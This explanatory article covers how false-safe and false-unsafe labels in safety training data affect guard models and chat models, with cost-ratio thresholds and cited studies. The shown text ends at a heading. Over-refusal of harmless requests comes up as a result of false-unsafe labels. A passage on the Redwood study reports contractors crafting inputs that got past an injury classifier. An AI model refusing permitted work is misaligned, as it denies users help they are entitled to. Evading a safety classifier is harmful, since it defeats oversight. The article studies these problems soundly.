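# Weighting false-safe and false-unsafe errors differently in safety training data

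## Two ways a safety label can be wrong

Safety training data is text that developers use to teach a language model, or a filter around one, to tell harmful content from harmless content. Each item, usually a prompt or a prompt with a model's response, is labeled safe or unsafe. Human annotators assign some of these labels and other language models assign the rest. Both sometimes label unsafe items as safe or safe items as unsafe.

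A false-unsafe label marks a safe exchange as unsafe, and a false-safe label marks an unsafe exchange as safe. In BeaverTails, a public dataset of more than 300,000 short conversations, a user asks how to hack Amazon to get free books, and the assistant replies, "You cannot legally hack Amazon to get free books." This exchange is labeled "unsafe". In SafeRLHF, a related dataset, a user asks for insults for French people, and the assistant supplies five, adding that they are meant to be offensive. This exchange is labeled "safe". In *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) found both errors with an algorithm that compares each label with the labels on similar texts.

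The Amazon reply has a false-unsafe label, which marks harmless content as unsafe. The insults have a false-safe label, which marks harmful content as safe. The label on the Amazon reply would be hard to defend, but the label on the insults is more debatable because how harmful they are depends partly on who is asking and why.

### Label errors and model errors

A label error is a mistake in the training data, while a model error occurs when the trained system misjudges new content. A model error is called a missed harm if the system passes harmful content, and a false alarm if it flags or refuses harmless content.

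A single wrong label may have little effect on a trained model, so false-safe labels don't necessarily produce missed harms one for one, or false-unsafe labels false alarms. A model can memorise single examples, but it mostly fits patterns that hold across many of them. If thousands of other polite refusals are labelled "safe", one bad label on the Amazon reply will have little effect. In experiments reported in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), researchers deliberately reversed a share of the labels saying which of two responses is better, trained models on the result, and counted how often each trained model's answers beat those of the model it started from. In one setting the win rate was 85.4% with no labels reversed, 80.4% with a fifth reversed and 69.8% with two fifths reversed. In another it fell from 72.2% to 64.6% and then 56.1%. The reversed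 labels made the models worse, but even with 40% of labels reversed, the trained models still won more often than they lost. The datasets covered helpful dialogue, summarisation and general instruction-following, so the figures apply only loosely to safety labels.

A model can also make errors when every label is right. *UniGuard* (2026), a paper on training safety filters, warns that false alarms may unfairly affect users whose language or context differs from the training data. Some apparent model errors are instead label errors in the test set. *CourtGuard* (2026) examined cases where its system disagreed with benchmark labels, and three human auditors unanimously sided with the system in a good number of them.

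### What developers use the labels for

Safety labels have three main uses: training guard models, marking preference pairs, and selecting example answers for fine-tuning. A wrong label has a different effect in each.

A guard model is a classifier that judges whether a prompt or response is safe, so that an operator can block what it flags. According to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), existing guards learn to predict a single verdict token, which means that one wrong label makes the whole training target wrong. The usual training loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the labelled verdict. Suppose a guard already gives a harmful response a 95% probability of being unsafe. With a correct label, the loss is about 0.05 and training barely changes the model. With a false-safe label, the loss is about 3.0, and training pushes the model's log-odds nineteen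 times as strongly, in the wrong direction. A false-unsafe label on a harmless response that the guard gives a 95% probability of being safe produces an equally strong push the other way. Plain cross-entropy therefore treats the two label errors alike.

Labelling errors that mostly go in one direction can add up to a bias in the trained model. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard that Alibaba's Qwen Team trained on more than 1.19 million samples. The team labelled part of the data by a vote among earlier Qwen models and acknowledges that the data "still contains annotation noise". It also found that using twice as many safe examples as in an even mix made the guard more permissive, so that it labelled some borderline test items safe instead of unsafe. The experiment changed the mix of examples, not the accuracy of their labels, but a surplus of false-safe labels would plausibly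 also make a guard more permissive.

Some guards check each token so that they can stop a response while the model is still writing it. For *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), the developers mark the point where a response turns harmful, label every token before it safe and every token from it onwards unsafe, and leave contested responses out of the loss. Tokens within 16 places of the turning point count five times as much as others in the first phase of training and three times as much in the second. An annotator who puts the turning point ten tokens too late therefore creates ten false-safe labels, all at the higher weight.

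A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". Developers use such pairs to train the chat model itself, often by direct preference optimisation (DPO). *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) gives the standard loss for a pair, which comes to:

loss = −log σ(β × (gain of chosen − gain of rejected))

A response's "gain" is the log of its probability under the model in training minus the log of its probability under a fixed reference model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the effect. Training lowers the loss by making the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. If a wrong label swaps the two, the sign inside the bracket flips, and the model learns to favour the response it should avoid.

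Safety labels enter preference pairs in several ways. For the Japanese model family in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), a judge model scored candidate responses to safety prompts from 1 to 5, and the developers took the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected. SafeDPO, a method that *BSO* (2026) describes, starts from pairs that people have ranked and uses binary safety labels to swap the order when the preferred response is labelled unsafe and the other safe. If the preferred response is harmful but falsely labelled safe, the swap does not happen and the model trains towards the harmful response. If the preferred response is harmless and useful but falsely labelled unsafe, and the other is a needless refusal correctly labelled safe, the swap happens when it should not and the model trains towards refusing. SafeDPO also adds an extra margin to pairs labelled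 as mixing safe and unsafe responses, which strengthens the second error and leaves the first pair without the margin it should have had. *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (2024) goes further and lets the safety labels set both the sign and the size of the preference, on the principle that helpfulness counts only once a response is safe.

When developers select example answers for fine-tuning, the label determines which texts the model will imitate but does not enter the loss. In *STAR-S* (2026), a method for teaching models to reason about safety rules, a moderation model checks generated answers and keeps those that refuse harmful requests or comply with harmless ones. The chat model then learns to reproduce these answers word by word. A false-safe label at this step adds a harmful answer to the training data as an example of good behaviour. A false-unsafe label discards a good answer,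 which does little harm if there are plenty of others like it. *GR-SAP* (2026) instead revises the answers that a guard model flags as unsafe, because its developers found that this gave better safety than dropping them. In that design, a harmless answer with a false-unsafe label may be rewritten as a refusal, and the chat model would then learn over-refusal, the habit of turning down harmless requests.

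### Error rates and the transition matrix

Two numbers describe how often labels go wrong. The false-safe rate, *a*, is the probability that truly unsafe content gets a safe label. The false-unsafe rate, *b*, is the probability that truly safe content gets an unsafe label. Together they fill a small table, the transition matrix, which gives the probability that each true class receives each label:

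| | Labelled safe | Labelled unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Truly safe | 1 − *b* | *b* |
| Truly unsafe | *a* | 1 − *a* |

Each row adds up to 1. For BeaverTails, Zhu and colleagues estimate *b* at 15.4% and *a* at 11.1%. Papers on label noise often use other symbols. For example, *To Smooth or Not?* (2021) writes the two rates as *e*₀ and *e*₁.

Both rates are fractions of the items that are truly safe or truly unsafe, not of the items labelled that way, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose 100 of 1,000 items are truly unsafe, and *a* and *b* are both 10%. Annotators then produce 10 false-safe labels and 90 false-unsafe ones. About 1% of the 820 safe labels are wrong, compared with half of the 180 unsafe labels.

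A single table for a whole dataset assumes class-conditional noise, meaning that the chance of a wrong label depends only on whether the content is truly safe or unsafe. This cannot be quite right, because it would give a set of bomb-making instructions the same chance of a false-safe label as a borderline joke. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini et al., 2016) calls the assumption an approximation of real-world corruption that can still be useful, and most of the theory relies on it.

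The assumption also gives a more exact reason why label errors need not become model errors. If an item has probability *p* of being truly unsafe, it has this probability of carrying an unsafe label:

*q* = (1 − *a*)*p* + *b*(1 − *p*)

If *a* and *b* are both 20%, an item with *p* = 0.6 has *q* = 0.56, and an item with *p* = 0.4 has *q* = 0.44. Both values move towards one half, but neither crosses it, so a model that learned *q* perfectly and picked the likelier verdict would make the same decisions as one that learned from clean labels. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) states that symmetric noise leaves the decision boundary unchanged. This requires equal rates, both below one half, and a cut-off at one half.

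### When to treat content as unsafe

Cost-sensitive learning means training a model or making decisions to minimise expected cost instead of the number of errors. It also requires a cost ratio *r*, which is how many times worse a missed harm is than a false alarm. If letting a harmful response through is ten times as bad as blocking a harmless one, *r* is 10.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) gives a short derivation of the best decision rule for any two-class problem. Suppose a false alarm has weight 1 and a missed harm has weight *r*, and let *p* be the probability that the content is harmful.

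- Treating the content as unsafe is a mistake only if it is harmless, so the expected cost is 1 − *p*.
- Treating it as safe is a mistake only if it is harmful, so the expected cost is *rp*.
- Treating it as unsafe is cheaper when 1 − *p* < *rp*, which rearranges to *p* > 1/(1 + *r*).

The threshold is 1/(1 + *r*). When *r* = 1, it is 0.5, and the rule is to choose the more likely class. When *r* = 10, it is 1/11, or about 0.09. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), a paper on sorting security alerts, weights a missed attack ten times as heavily as a false alarm and gets the same threshold.

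If a response has a 20% chance of being harmful and *r* = 10, passing it has an expected cost of 2 and blocking it 0.8, so the system should block it even though it is probably harmless. It can be optimal to act as if one class is true when the other is more probable, which Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, regards as the essence of the subject. Elkan gives the example of a bank that declines a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

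The derivation assigns zero cost to correct decisions. This doesn't affect the choice, which depends only on how much more a wrong decision costs than a correct one. The derivation also requires *p* to be accurate, which is a more serious condition. Ling and Sheng point out that some classifiers estimate probabilities poorly but still rank items in roughly the right order. For those, they suggest choosing the threshold by testing different values on held-out data.

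The two kinds of error can also be weighted earlier, during training. In theory, keeping the cut-off at 0.5 and multiplying the weight of every harmless example by 1/*r* gives the same decisions as moving the cut-off. At *r* = 10, each harmless example would count for a tenth as much as a harmful one. Neither method uses *a* or *b*, because *r* weights the trained model's errors rather than errors in the labels. A wrong label matters only through the model errors it causes, and *r* alone does not determine how much it matters.

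### Four answers

Data-quality scores summarize how reliable a dataset's labels are, and training methods determine how much each label counts. The question is whether either should treat false-safe labels differently from false-unsafe ones.

One answer is to weight false-safe errors more heavily, because harmful content marked as harmless can mislead training and make a model unsafe. Liu (2023), in *The Importance of Human-Labeled Data in the Era of LLMs*, illustrates this with a mislabelled recipe for a Molotov cocktail. Another is to keep labels and scores neutral and put the caution into the threshold, as Elkan advises in recommending that models learn from the data as given and that the seriousness of each error be considered when deciding. A third is not to treat false-unsafe errors as less serious, since *UniGuard* warns that over-blocking suppresses legitimate discussion and may burden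 some users unfairly. The last is to add a third label for content whose harmfulness depends on context or policy, such as the "controversial" category in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*.

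## The case for weighting false-safe errors more heavily

The main argument for weighting false-safe labels more heavily is that missed harms can do more damage than false alarms. A user who gets a needless refusal can rephrase the question or look elsewhere, but nobody can undo an injury from a weapon that a model helped to build. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026), a paper on filtering prompts and messages, calls letting a toxic exchange go ahead a "critical failure" and blocking a harmless one a "utility loss". Its system blocks when the classifier is unsure. In *GuardPaint*, Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues (2026) describe a system that checks pictures while an image model generates them and repaints any part that shows nudity or violence. They call missing such content "far more costly than a false positive", which here means repainting something harmless.

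Both papers are about the errors of a finished system, but Liu applies the concern to labels. Liu's example, the Molotov cocktail recipe, comes from a dataset published by Anthropic, where its harm rating is 1 on a scale that runs to 4. Such errors would plausibly make a model less safe, but Liu does not measure the effect.

A few false-safe labels may also do disproportionate damage, because harmful content is rare in ordinary use. In the data behind *TWGuard* (2026), a guard model for Taiwan, 7.2% of items were unsafe. A false-unsafe label on a cooking question is outweighed by many similar examples with correct labels, while a false-safe label on a recipe for nerve gas may have only a few to outweigh it. This argument is weaker for datasets that developers design to contain a lot of harm. In *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025), 46% of the 265,000 question-and-answer pairs are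 unsafe. Experiments that fine-tune models on small amounts of harmful data test the claim more directly.

Counting errors also hides how bad each one is. The dataset behind *Paved with True Intents* (2026) labels a request for ways to insult someone "Completely Harmful", the top of a four-point scale that the developers later collapse into two labels. A wrong label on this request then counts exactly as much as a wrong label on a request for weapons advice. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) kept four levels and found that 61% of responses were less harmful than the prompt, 36% were at the same level and 3% were worse. A yes-or-no label would miss any change from one unsafe level to another.

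A paper on robot navigation, *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026), uses a score that could avoid the problem of counting all errors equally. Its "cost detection rate" is the cost of the detected failures divided by the cost of all failures. Suppose nine insults with a cost of 1 each and one weapons guide with a cost of 50 are all wrongly labeled safe. A reviewer who catches the insults but misses the guide has found 90% of the errors, but the cost detection rate is 9/59, or about 15%.

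### Building caution into losses and labels

A developer who accepts the argument can apply it by changing the loss function, the mix of training examples, the rule for settling disagreements between annotators, or the choice of which labels to review.

The most direct method is to multiply the loss on every example labelled unsafe by *r*. The table shows the effect on four invented examples when *r* = 5. The plain loss is cross-entropy.

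| Example | Label | Guard's probability of "unsafe" | Plain loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons instructions | Unsafe (correct) | 0.6 | 0.51 | 2.55 |
| Chemistry homework | Safe (correct) | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Advice on poisoning | Safe (false-safe) | 0.9 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Polite refusal | Unsafe (false-unsafe) | 0.1 | 2.30 | 11.51 |

With plain losses, the false-safe label and the false-unsafe label each make up 43% of the total. With weighted losses, the false-safe label makes up 14% and the false-unsafe label 69%. The weight has to depend on the label, because nobody knows in advance which labels are wrong. Weighting therefore helps by making the correct unsafe labels on similar content count for more, not by correcting the false-safe label itself.

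Suppose the training data contains ten nearly identical harmful texts, three labelled unsafe and seven falsely labelled safe. A guard that fits the unweighted loss perfectly will give such texts a 30% probability of being unsafe and, with a cut-off of 50%, pass them. With *r* = 5, each unsafe label counts five times, so the probability becomes (5 × 3)/(5 × 3 + 7), or 68%, and the guard flags them. But the guard will also flag ten nearly identical harmless texts if three are falsely labelled unsafe, because the arithmetic is the same.

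Resampling, where the developer draws an unsafe example five times as often, has the same effect on average as counting it five times. Some developers do both, which makes the total weight harder to see. When Dhoot and colleagues train the part of their system that repaints images, they give safe images a weight of 1, nudity 5 and violence 12. They also fill each batch of 16 with eight safe images, four of nudity and four of violence. Violent images are a quarter of the batch but carry 63% of the weight. Other terms in the same loss favour safe images, to keep harmless pictures intact.

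*TWGuard* compares two versions of its model, one trained on a balanced mix of safe and unsafe items and the other on the natural mix. The balanced version caught slightly more unsafe content but raised more false alarms, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was slightly lower. Sampling can also depend on severity. For *GrandGuard* (2026), a dataset on elderly people's conversations with chatbots, 60 people rated the harmfulness of each type of risk from 1 to 7, and the developers used the ratings to decide how many examples of each type to collect.

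Annotation rules can favor unsafe labels before training starts. Suppose two annotators label each item, and each independently mislabels 10% of harmful items and 10% of harmless ones. If every item they disagree on is labeled unsafe, a harmful item is labeled safe only when both annotators miss it, so the false-safe rate falls to 1%. A harmless item is labeled unsafe when either annotator is wrong, so the false-unsafe rate rises to 19%.

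*Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern for an automated judge that leans towards "unsafe". Three annotators each checked 76 items that the judge had labelled safe and 76 that it had labelled unsafe. Together they disputed 4 of 228 safe labels and 27 of 228 unsafe ones. In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), annotators instead give borderline cases a middling score, which can trigger another inspection.

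Extra review of items labelled safe can correct false-safe labels without adding many false-unsafe ones, but when false-safe labels are rare, it takes many reviews to find each one. In the earlier example of 1,000 items, 10 of the 820 safe labels and 90 of the 180 unsafe labels were wrong. Random checks would find an average of one error per 82 safe labels reviewed and one per two unsafe labels reviewed. Checking the safe labels is therefore the better use of time only if a false-safe label does more than 41 times as much damage as a false-unsafe one.

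Social media platforms have the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), a paper on auditing platforms under EU law, gives 1 in 1,000 as a typical frequency for violations that moderation has missed. An auditor would have to check about 380,000 randomly chosen items to estimate a rate that low to within 10% of its value with 95% confidence. Algorithms that pick out suspicious labels, like the one Zhu and colleagues used on BeaverTails, can make finding errors much less work.

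In practice, unsafe labels sometimes get more review than safe ones. *Aegis2.0* (2025), which presents a dataset for training guard models, reports audits of 10–15% of each batch of data. Beyond that, if annotators voted a conversation safe, the response kept that label. If they voted it unsafe, a panel of language models checked whether the response was harmful, since it might have been a refusal. This check removes false-unsafe labels but not false-safe ones. The rule for prompts is more cautious, and counts a prompt as unsafe if it tries to draw out a harmful response, even when its own wording is harmless.

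### Where the cost ratio could come from

Dhoot and colleagues justify their weights by the unequal severity of the two errors. This explains why the weights should be above 1, but not why they should be 5 and 12 instead of 2 and 30. A classifier elsewhere in their system has weights of 1, 5 and 2, but there the 5 compensates for a shortage of examples in that class, not for the severity of an error.

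Developers can also adjust the weights until the errors look acceptable. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes small classifiers that detect requests for help with cyberattacks from the internal activations of Google's Gemini. The researchers chose each classifier's threshold by minimising a weighted sum of error rates. At first they gave missed attacks a weight of 1 and false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50. This led to "extremely high false negative rates", so they raised the weight on missed attacks to 5. For one classifier, the miss rate on short attack prompts fell from 16.7% to 8.6%, while false alarms rose from 0.2% to 0.7% on ordinary short prompts and from 2.0% to 6.7% on harmless questions about security.

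A weight of 50 on false alarms and 5 on misses can still imply that a missed attack is much worse than a false alarm, because the weights apply to error rates and attacks are rare. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, a one-point rise in the false-alarm rate affects 999 times as many prompts as a one-point rise in the miss rate. Weighting the false-alarm rate ten times as heavily then implies that one missed attack is about 100 times as bad as one false alarm. If one prompt in ten were an attack, the same weights would imply that a miss is slightly less bad than a false alarm (*r* = 0.9). Readers can therefore infer little about *r* from published weights unless the developer also reports how common harmful content is.

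A survey could supply a figure from outside the development team. There appears to be no published estimate of *r* for language-model safety data, and the closest work is a study of hate speech. In *How do you feel?*, Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues (2023) showed 136 social media users in their main survey posts and a fictional platform's decisions about them. Half of the participants rated how strongly they agreed or disagreed with the decisions using any numbers they liked, which the researchers then rescaled, and half used a fixed 100-level scale. Missed hate speech scored −28.1 on the open scale and wrongly flagged posts scored −16.7, which gives an *r* of about 1.7. On the fixed scale the scores were −62.4 and −51.0, which gives an *r* of about 1.2. These scores suggest the opposite of what the researchers conclude in their discussion, which is that users would rather tolerate hate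 speech than see an innocent user punished.

The conclusion has more support when correct decisions are counted too, as they should be when setting a threshold. On the open scale, participants rated catching a hateful post at 18.2 and leaving a harmless one alone at 36.3. The gap is therefore about 46 points between catching and missing hate speech, and about 53 between leaving a harmless post alone and flagging it. This gives an *r* of about 0.9, and the same calculation on the fixed scale gives 1.0. The sample was small and the posts were tweets, so the result doesn't show how to weight errors about weapons advice, but it suggests that developers shouldn't assume a large *r* for every kind of harm.

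Severity ratings like those for *GrandGuard* are easier to collect, but they don't measure how many times worse one error is than another. A 6 on a seven-point scale is worse than a 3, but not necessarily twice as bad, which is why Lammerts and colleagues chose an open scale.

The choice of survey respondents also matters. Needless refusals burden users, while many of the people whom weapons advice or fraud would hurt never use the model. Developers, who usually pick the weights, have their own commercial and legal interests. Liu adds that policies on tolerable violence differ between regions, so a value of *r* that suits one country may not suit another.

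### One ratio for every kind of harm

If the argument for it is severity, a single *r* is hard to defend. Even *GuardPaint* gives violence more than twice the weight of nudity. Ji and colleagues sort unsafe answers into three levels. Minor harm (13.5% of those answers) is short-lived, and people recover from it without outside help. Moderate harm (72.5%) usually breaks the law and calls for a government or professional response. Severe harm (14%) is widespread and lasting, often affects whole groups, and takes national or international resources to repair.

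Suppose that missing a minor harm is as bad as one false alarm, missing a moderate harm is ten times as bad, and missing a severe harm is a hundred times as bad. Suppose also that, given the mix of harms in the data, the average miss is about 21 times as bad as a false alarm. A developer who gave every miss a weight of 21 would weight minor harms 21 times too heavily and severe harms only about a fifth as heavily as they should.

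Separate weights require reliable severity labels, which are harder to get than safe/unsafe labels. Ji and colleagues trained a classifier that was 93% accurate at telling safe from unsafe answers but 85% accurate at assigning severity, and it put only 64% of the severe answers in the severe category. When the same researchers train a model to score how harmful responses are, the loss uses only a binary harmful/harmless label. Human annotators disagree even about binary labels. In the data for *Paved with True Intents*, 27.5% of the prompts that annotators relabelled got a different binary label.

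OpenAI grades violations by severity without choosing an *r*. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method used for GPT-5 that multiplies a response's helpfulness by its safety, each scored from 0 to 1, to get its reward. A severe violation has a safety score of 0, so the reward is 0 however helpful the response is. A very helpful response with a borderline violation might get 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The researchers found that the method made the model's remaining safety failures less severe. But a safe and completely useless reply to a harmless question also gets 0, so the formula supports grading harms by severity more than it supports ranking missed harms above false alarms.

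A developer who can't settle on *r* can limit the rate of missed harms instead. *Safety-Aware Cascaded Inference for Crop Damage Assessment with Controlled Error Trade-offs* (2026), a paper on crop insurance, describes this approach, known as Neyman–Pearson classification, which sets a maximum error rate for one class and minimises the error rate for the other. A safety team might allow 1% missed harms for weapons advice and 10% for insults, and minimise false alarms within those limits. The team wouldn't have to agree on *r*, but its limits would still imply one. If the guard has to flag everything with more than a 2% chance of being harmful to meet the limit for weapons advice, the team has in effect accepted an *r* of 49.

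## The case for neutral labels and a cautious threshold

A developer can accept that missed harms are worse than false alarms and still keep that judgement out of the training data. On this view, a label should record whether content is harmful, and training should estimate the probability of harm as accurately as possible. The relative severity of the two errors should matter only when somebody decides what to block. Similarly, a weather forecaster who thinks there is a 20% chance of rain should say 20%, even if most listeners would rather carry an umbrella unnecessarily than get wet.

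One model can then serve people who disagree about *r*. Suppose a guard estimates a 15% chance that a question about picking locks is harmful. A homework app for children with *r* = 20 has a threshold of about 5% and blocks the question. A forum for locksmiths with *r* = 2 has a threshold of about 33% and allows it. Either service can later adjust its threshold by changing *r*.

Error weights applied during training are harder to change. MetaCost (Domingos, 1999) estimates the probability of each class for every training example, relabels the example with the class that has the lowest expected weighted error, and trains a final model on the new labels. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) notes that changing the weights then requires retraining. With *r* = 10, MetaCost would label a text unsafe even if it were 85% likely to be harmless. An annotation rule that labels every doubtful text "unsafe"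 has much the same effect.

There is also a risk of counting the same caution twice. Suppose a developer gives unsafe examples ten times the weight of safe ones, and an operator who doesn't know this sets the threshold at 1/11 to get *r* = 10. The weighting multiplies the model's odds of harm by ten, so the model outputs 1/11 when the true probability is 1/101, and the effective *r* is 100.

### Elkan's theorem

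Elkan worked out exactly how class proportions and thresholds trade off. Suppose a learning algorithm uses a cut-off of *p*₀ and the developer wants the decisions that a cut-off of *p*\* would give. The developer should multiply the number of safe examples by

[*p*\*/(1 − *p*\*)] × [(1 − *p*₀)/*p*₀]

or, as the *mlr Tutorial* (2016), a guide to a machine-learning package, puts it, multiply the number of unsafe examples by the inverse. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, the second factor is 1. With *r* = 10, *p*\* is 1/11 and the first factor is 1/10. A developer who has 1,000 unsafe and 1,000 safe examples would therefore keep all the unsafe ones and a random 100 of the safe ones.

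Suppose a kind of request sits exactly on the threshold, with 10 harmful examples for every 100 harmless ones. Its probability of harm is 10/110, or 1/11. After the developer deletes nine tenths of the harmless examples, 10 of each remain and the probability is 50%. The requests now above 50% are the same ones that were above 1/11 before.

Elkan's proof uses a second theorem, about base rates. The base rate is the share of all content that is unsafe, and the odds of harm are *p*/(1 − *p*). If the base rate changes and nothing else does, then

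new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds ÷ old base-rate odds)

In the example, the base rate rises from 50% (odds of 1) to 1,000 in 1,100, or 91% (odds of 10), so the odds of harm for every request rise tenfold. A request with a 20% chance of being harmful now gets a score of 71%. That score is on the correct side of 50%, but an operator can no longer read it as the chance that the request is harmful. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey, therefore limits rebalancing to cases where the user wants decisions at one given threshold, not unbiased probabilities.

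The theorem also requires that the remaining safe examples resemble the deleted ones. A developer who drops easy questions about cooking and keeps harmless questions about poisons breaks this condition, so the formula no longer gives the right number.

Elkan proves the theorem but advises against relying on it, preferring to leave the data as it is. The argument concerns two learning methods that were standard in 2001. A naive Bayes classifier models each class separately, so deleting safe examples changes little except its estimate of how common safe content is, and moving the threshold has the same effect. A decision tree, which classifies items through a series of tests, ends up with roughly the same tests whatever the class proportions. In both cases the developer discards 900 examples for little or no benefit.

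An explicit decision can also account for how serious an error is in each case. In Elkan's example, approving a fraudulent card payment costs the bank the amount of the payment, so the threshold should be lower for large payments than for small ones. A guard could similarly use *r* = 2 for insults and *r* = 1,000 for nerve agents, so that content with a 1% chance of being harmful would pass in the first case but not the second. Keeping only a tenth of the safe examples instead builds in *r* = 10 for all content.

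### Weighting compared with moving the threshold

If weighting examples during training only moves the classifier's threshold, a developer can get the same result by adjusting the threshold directly. Zhao (2007), in *Instance weighting versus threshold adjusting for cost-sensitive classification*, tested this on 13 public datasets, including medical diagnoses and credit applications. Zhao trained six kinds of classifier with cost ratios of 1:5, 1:1 and 5:1 and drew an ROC curve for each. An ROC curve plots the share of positive cases caught against the share of negative cases wrongly flagged at every possible threshold. If two versions of a classifier have the same curve, moving the threshold on one can reproduce the results of the other.

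For naive Bayes the curves hardly changed with the cost ratio, and for logistic regression and neural networks they changed only slightly. For decision trees and two kinds of rule-based classifier the curves changed a lot and crossed, so each version was best near the cost ratio it was trained for. Zhao concludes that moving the threshold is enough for the first three methods but not for the others. This seems to conflict with Elkan's view that class proportions matter little to decision trees, although Elkan warns that pruning, the step that cuts a finished tree back, is very sensitive to them. Guard models are neural networks, so Zhao's result favours moving the threshold. But the networks in the experiment were tiny by current standards, and neither type of error counted more than five times as much as the other.

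More recent evidence comes from medicine, where the positive class is often rare. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained models on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. They balanced the classes by duplicating rare cases, deleting common ones, or creating synthetic rare cases by interpolating between existing ones (SMOTE). None of these methods consistently improved how well the models ranked patients by risk, and all of them made the predicted probabilities less accurate.

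In one dataset, 4% of people had undiagnosed diabetes. A standard model's ranking score was 0.83 whether it was trained on the original data or on data rebalanced by duplication or deletion. But its Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, rose from 0.027 to 0.162 with duplication and 0.184 with deletion. The rebalanced models' risk estimates were therefore much less accurate than telling every patient that their risk is 4%, which would score about 0.038.

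A developer can sometimes repair the damage by applying Elkan's base-rate formula in reverse. For example, someone who kept a tenth of the safe examples can divide the model's odds of "unsafe" by ten. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026), which covers five datasets and two kinds of tree-based model, confirms that a correction of this type works after deletion. It fails after SMOTE, because the synthetic cases SMOTE adds change what the rare class looks like as well as how common it is. Developers who add synthetic harmful prompts to a safety dataset may face the same problem.

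### Two guards trained on the same data

*AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest thing to a direct test on guard models, though an incidental one. It describes a safety dataset from Nvidia whose annotators could choose "Needs Caution" when they couldn't tell whether a text was safe, which they did for about 13% of the data. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, in two ways on the same 11,000 examples. They counted "Needs Caution" as unsafe for the "defensive" version and as safe for the "permissive" version.

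The table compares the two with the original Llama Guard on three test sets. Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe items that the guard flags. The area under the precision-recall curve summarises both across all thresholds, so it measures how well a guard ranks content. F1 depends on the single threshold the guard uses.

| Test set | Measure | Original | Defensive | Permissive |
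|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | Area | 0.930 | 0.941 | 0.941 |
| AEGIS | F1 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| OpenAI moderation | Area | 0.845 | 0.844 | 0.847 |
| OpenAI moderation | F1 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| ToxicChat | Area | 0.664 | 0.699 | 0.703 |
| ToxicChat | F1 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The two fine-tuned guards rank content almost equally well on every test set. Their F1 scores differ because they place the cutoff between safe and unsafe at different points. The defensive guard's cutoff suits the AEGIS labels and the permissive guard's suits OpenAI's, so neither guard is better in general. On the AEGIS test set, defensive fine-tuning raised the original Llama Guard's area under the curve by only 0.011 but its F1 by 0.23. A lower threshold on the original model might have achieved much of that F1 gain without any training.

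If this holds generally, cautious labels give a developer little that a cautious threshold would not, and they leave the operator with less choice. But one pair of models isn't enough to show that it does. Both guards started from the same model, which already ranked the AEGIS test items well, so they may have inherited their similar rankings from it. Two curves can also cross and still have equal areas under them, and a very cautious operator cares only about the end of the curve where the guard catches nearly all unsafe content.

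Of the test set's 1,199 items, 148 are themselves labelled "Needs Caution". Ghosh and colleagues don't say whether they counted these as safe or unsafe, and counting them as unsafe would favour the defensive guard. The experiment also changed only ambiguous labels, where either answer is defensible. Marking clear weapons instructions as safe might damage the ranking itself. Both guards did well on clear cases. Of 100 plainly dangerous prompts in the SimpleSafetyTests benchmark, the defensive guard flagged all 100 and the permissive one flagged 98.

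### A filter with a threshold of 0.2%

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested how low a threshold can go. They had a language model continue stories and trained a classifier to reject any continuation in which somebody gets hurt. When the classifier rejected one, the model wrote another.

They based their thresholds on human comparisons of filtered and unfiltered continuations rather than on a value of *r*. They lowered the threshold as far as they could while remaining confident that people would prefer the filtered text at least 48% of the time, where 50% means no loss of quality. The thresholds for their four classifiers were about 0.2%, which would imply an *r* of roughly 500 if the classifiers' probabilities were accurate.

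On about 100,000 new examples, each classifier missed two or three of the 2,447 that contained injuries. Each also rejected about a quarter of the harmless ones, yet people preferred the filtered text between 49.2% and 49.6% of the time. These rejections did little harm because the model could generate another continuation. But when a guard blocks a user's question, the user has no equally good question to ask instead, and a chatbot that turned away a quarter of harmless questions would be close to useless. The result therefore supports very low thresholds much more strongly for filtering a model's own drafts than for filtering users' questions.

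The study by Ziegler and colleagues is weaker evidence for neutral labels than for a cautious threshold, because its training data was cautious too. They counted every "Unsure" label as an injury and repeated injurious examples up to five times. The low threshold also did not protect against deliberate attacks. Contractors using a tool that suggested word changes took an average of 26 minutes to write an injurious example that got past the most heavily trained classifier.

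### Where a threshold falls short

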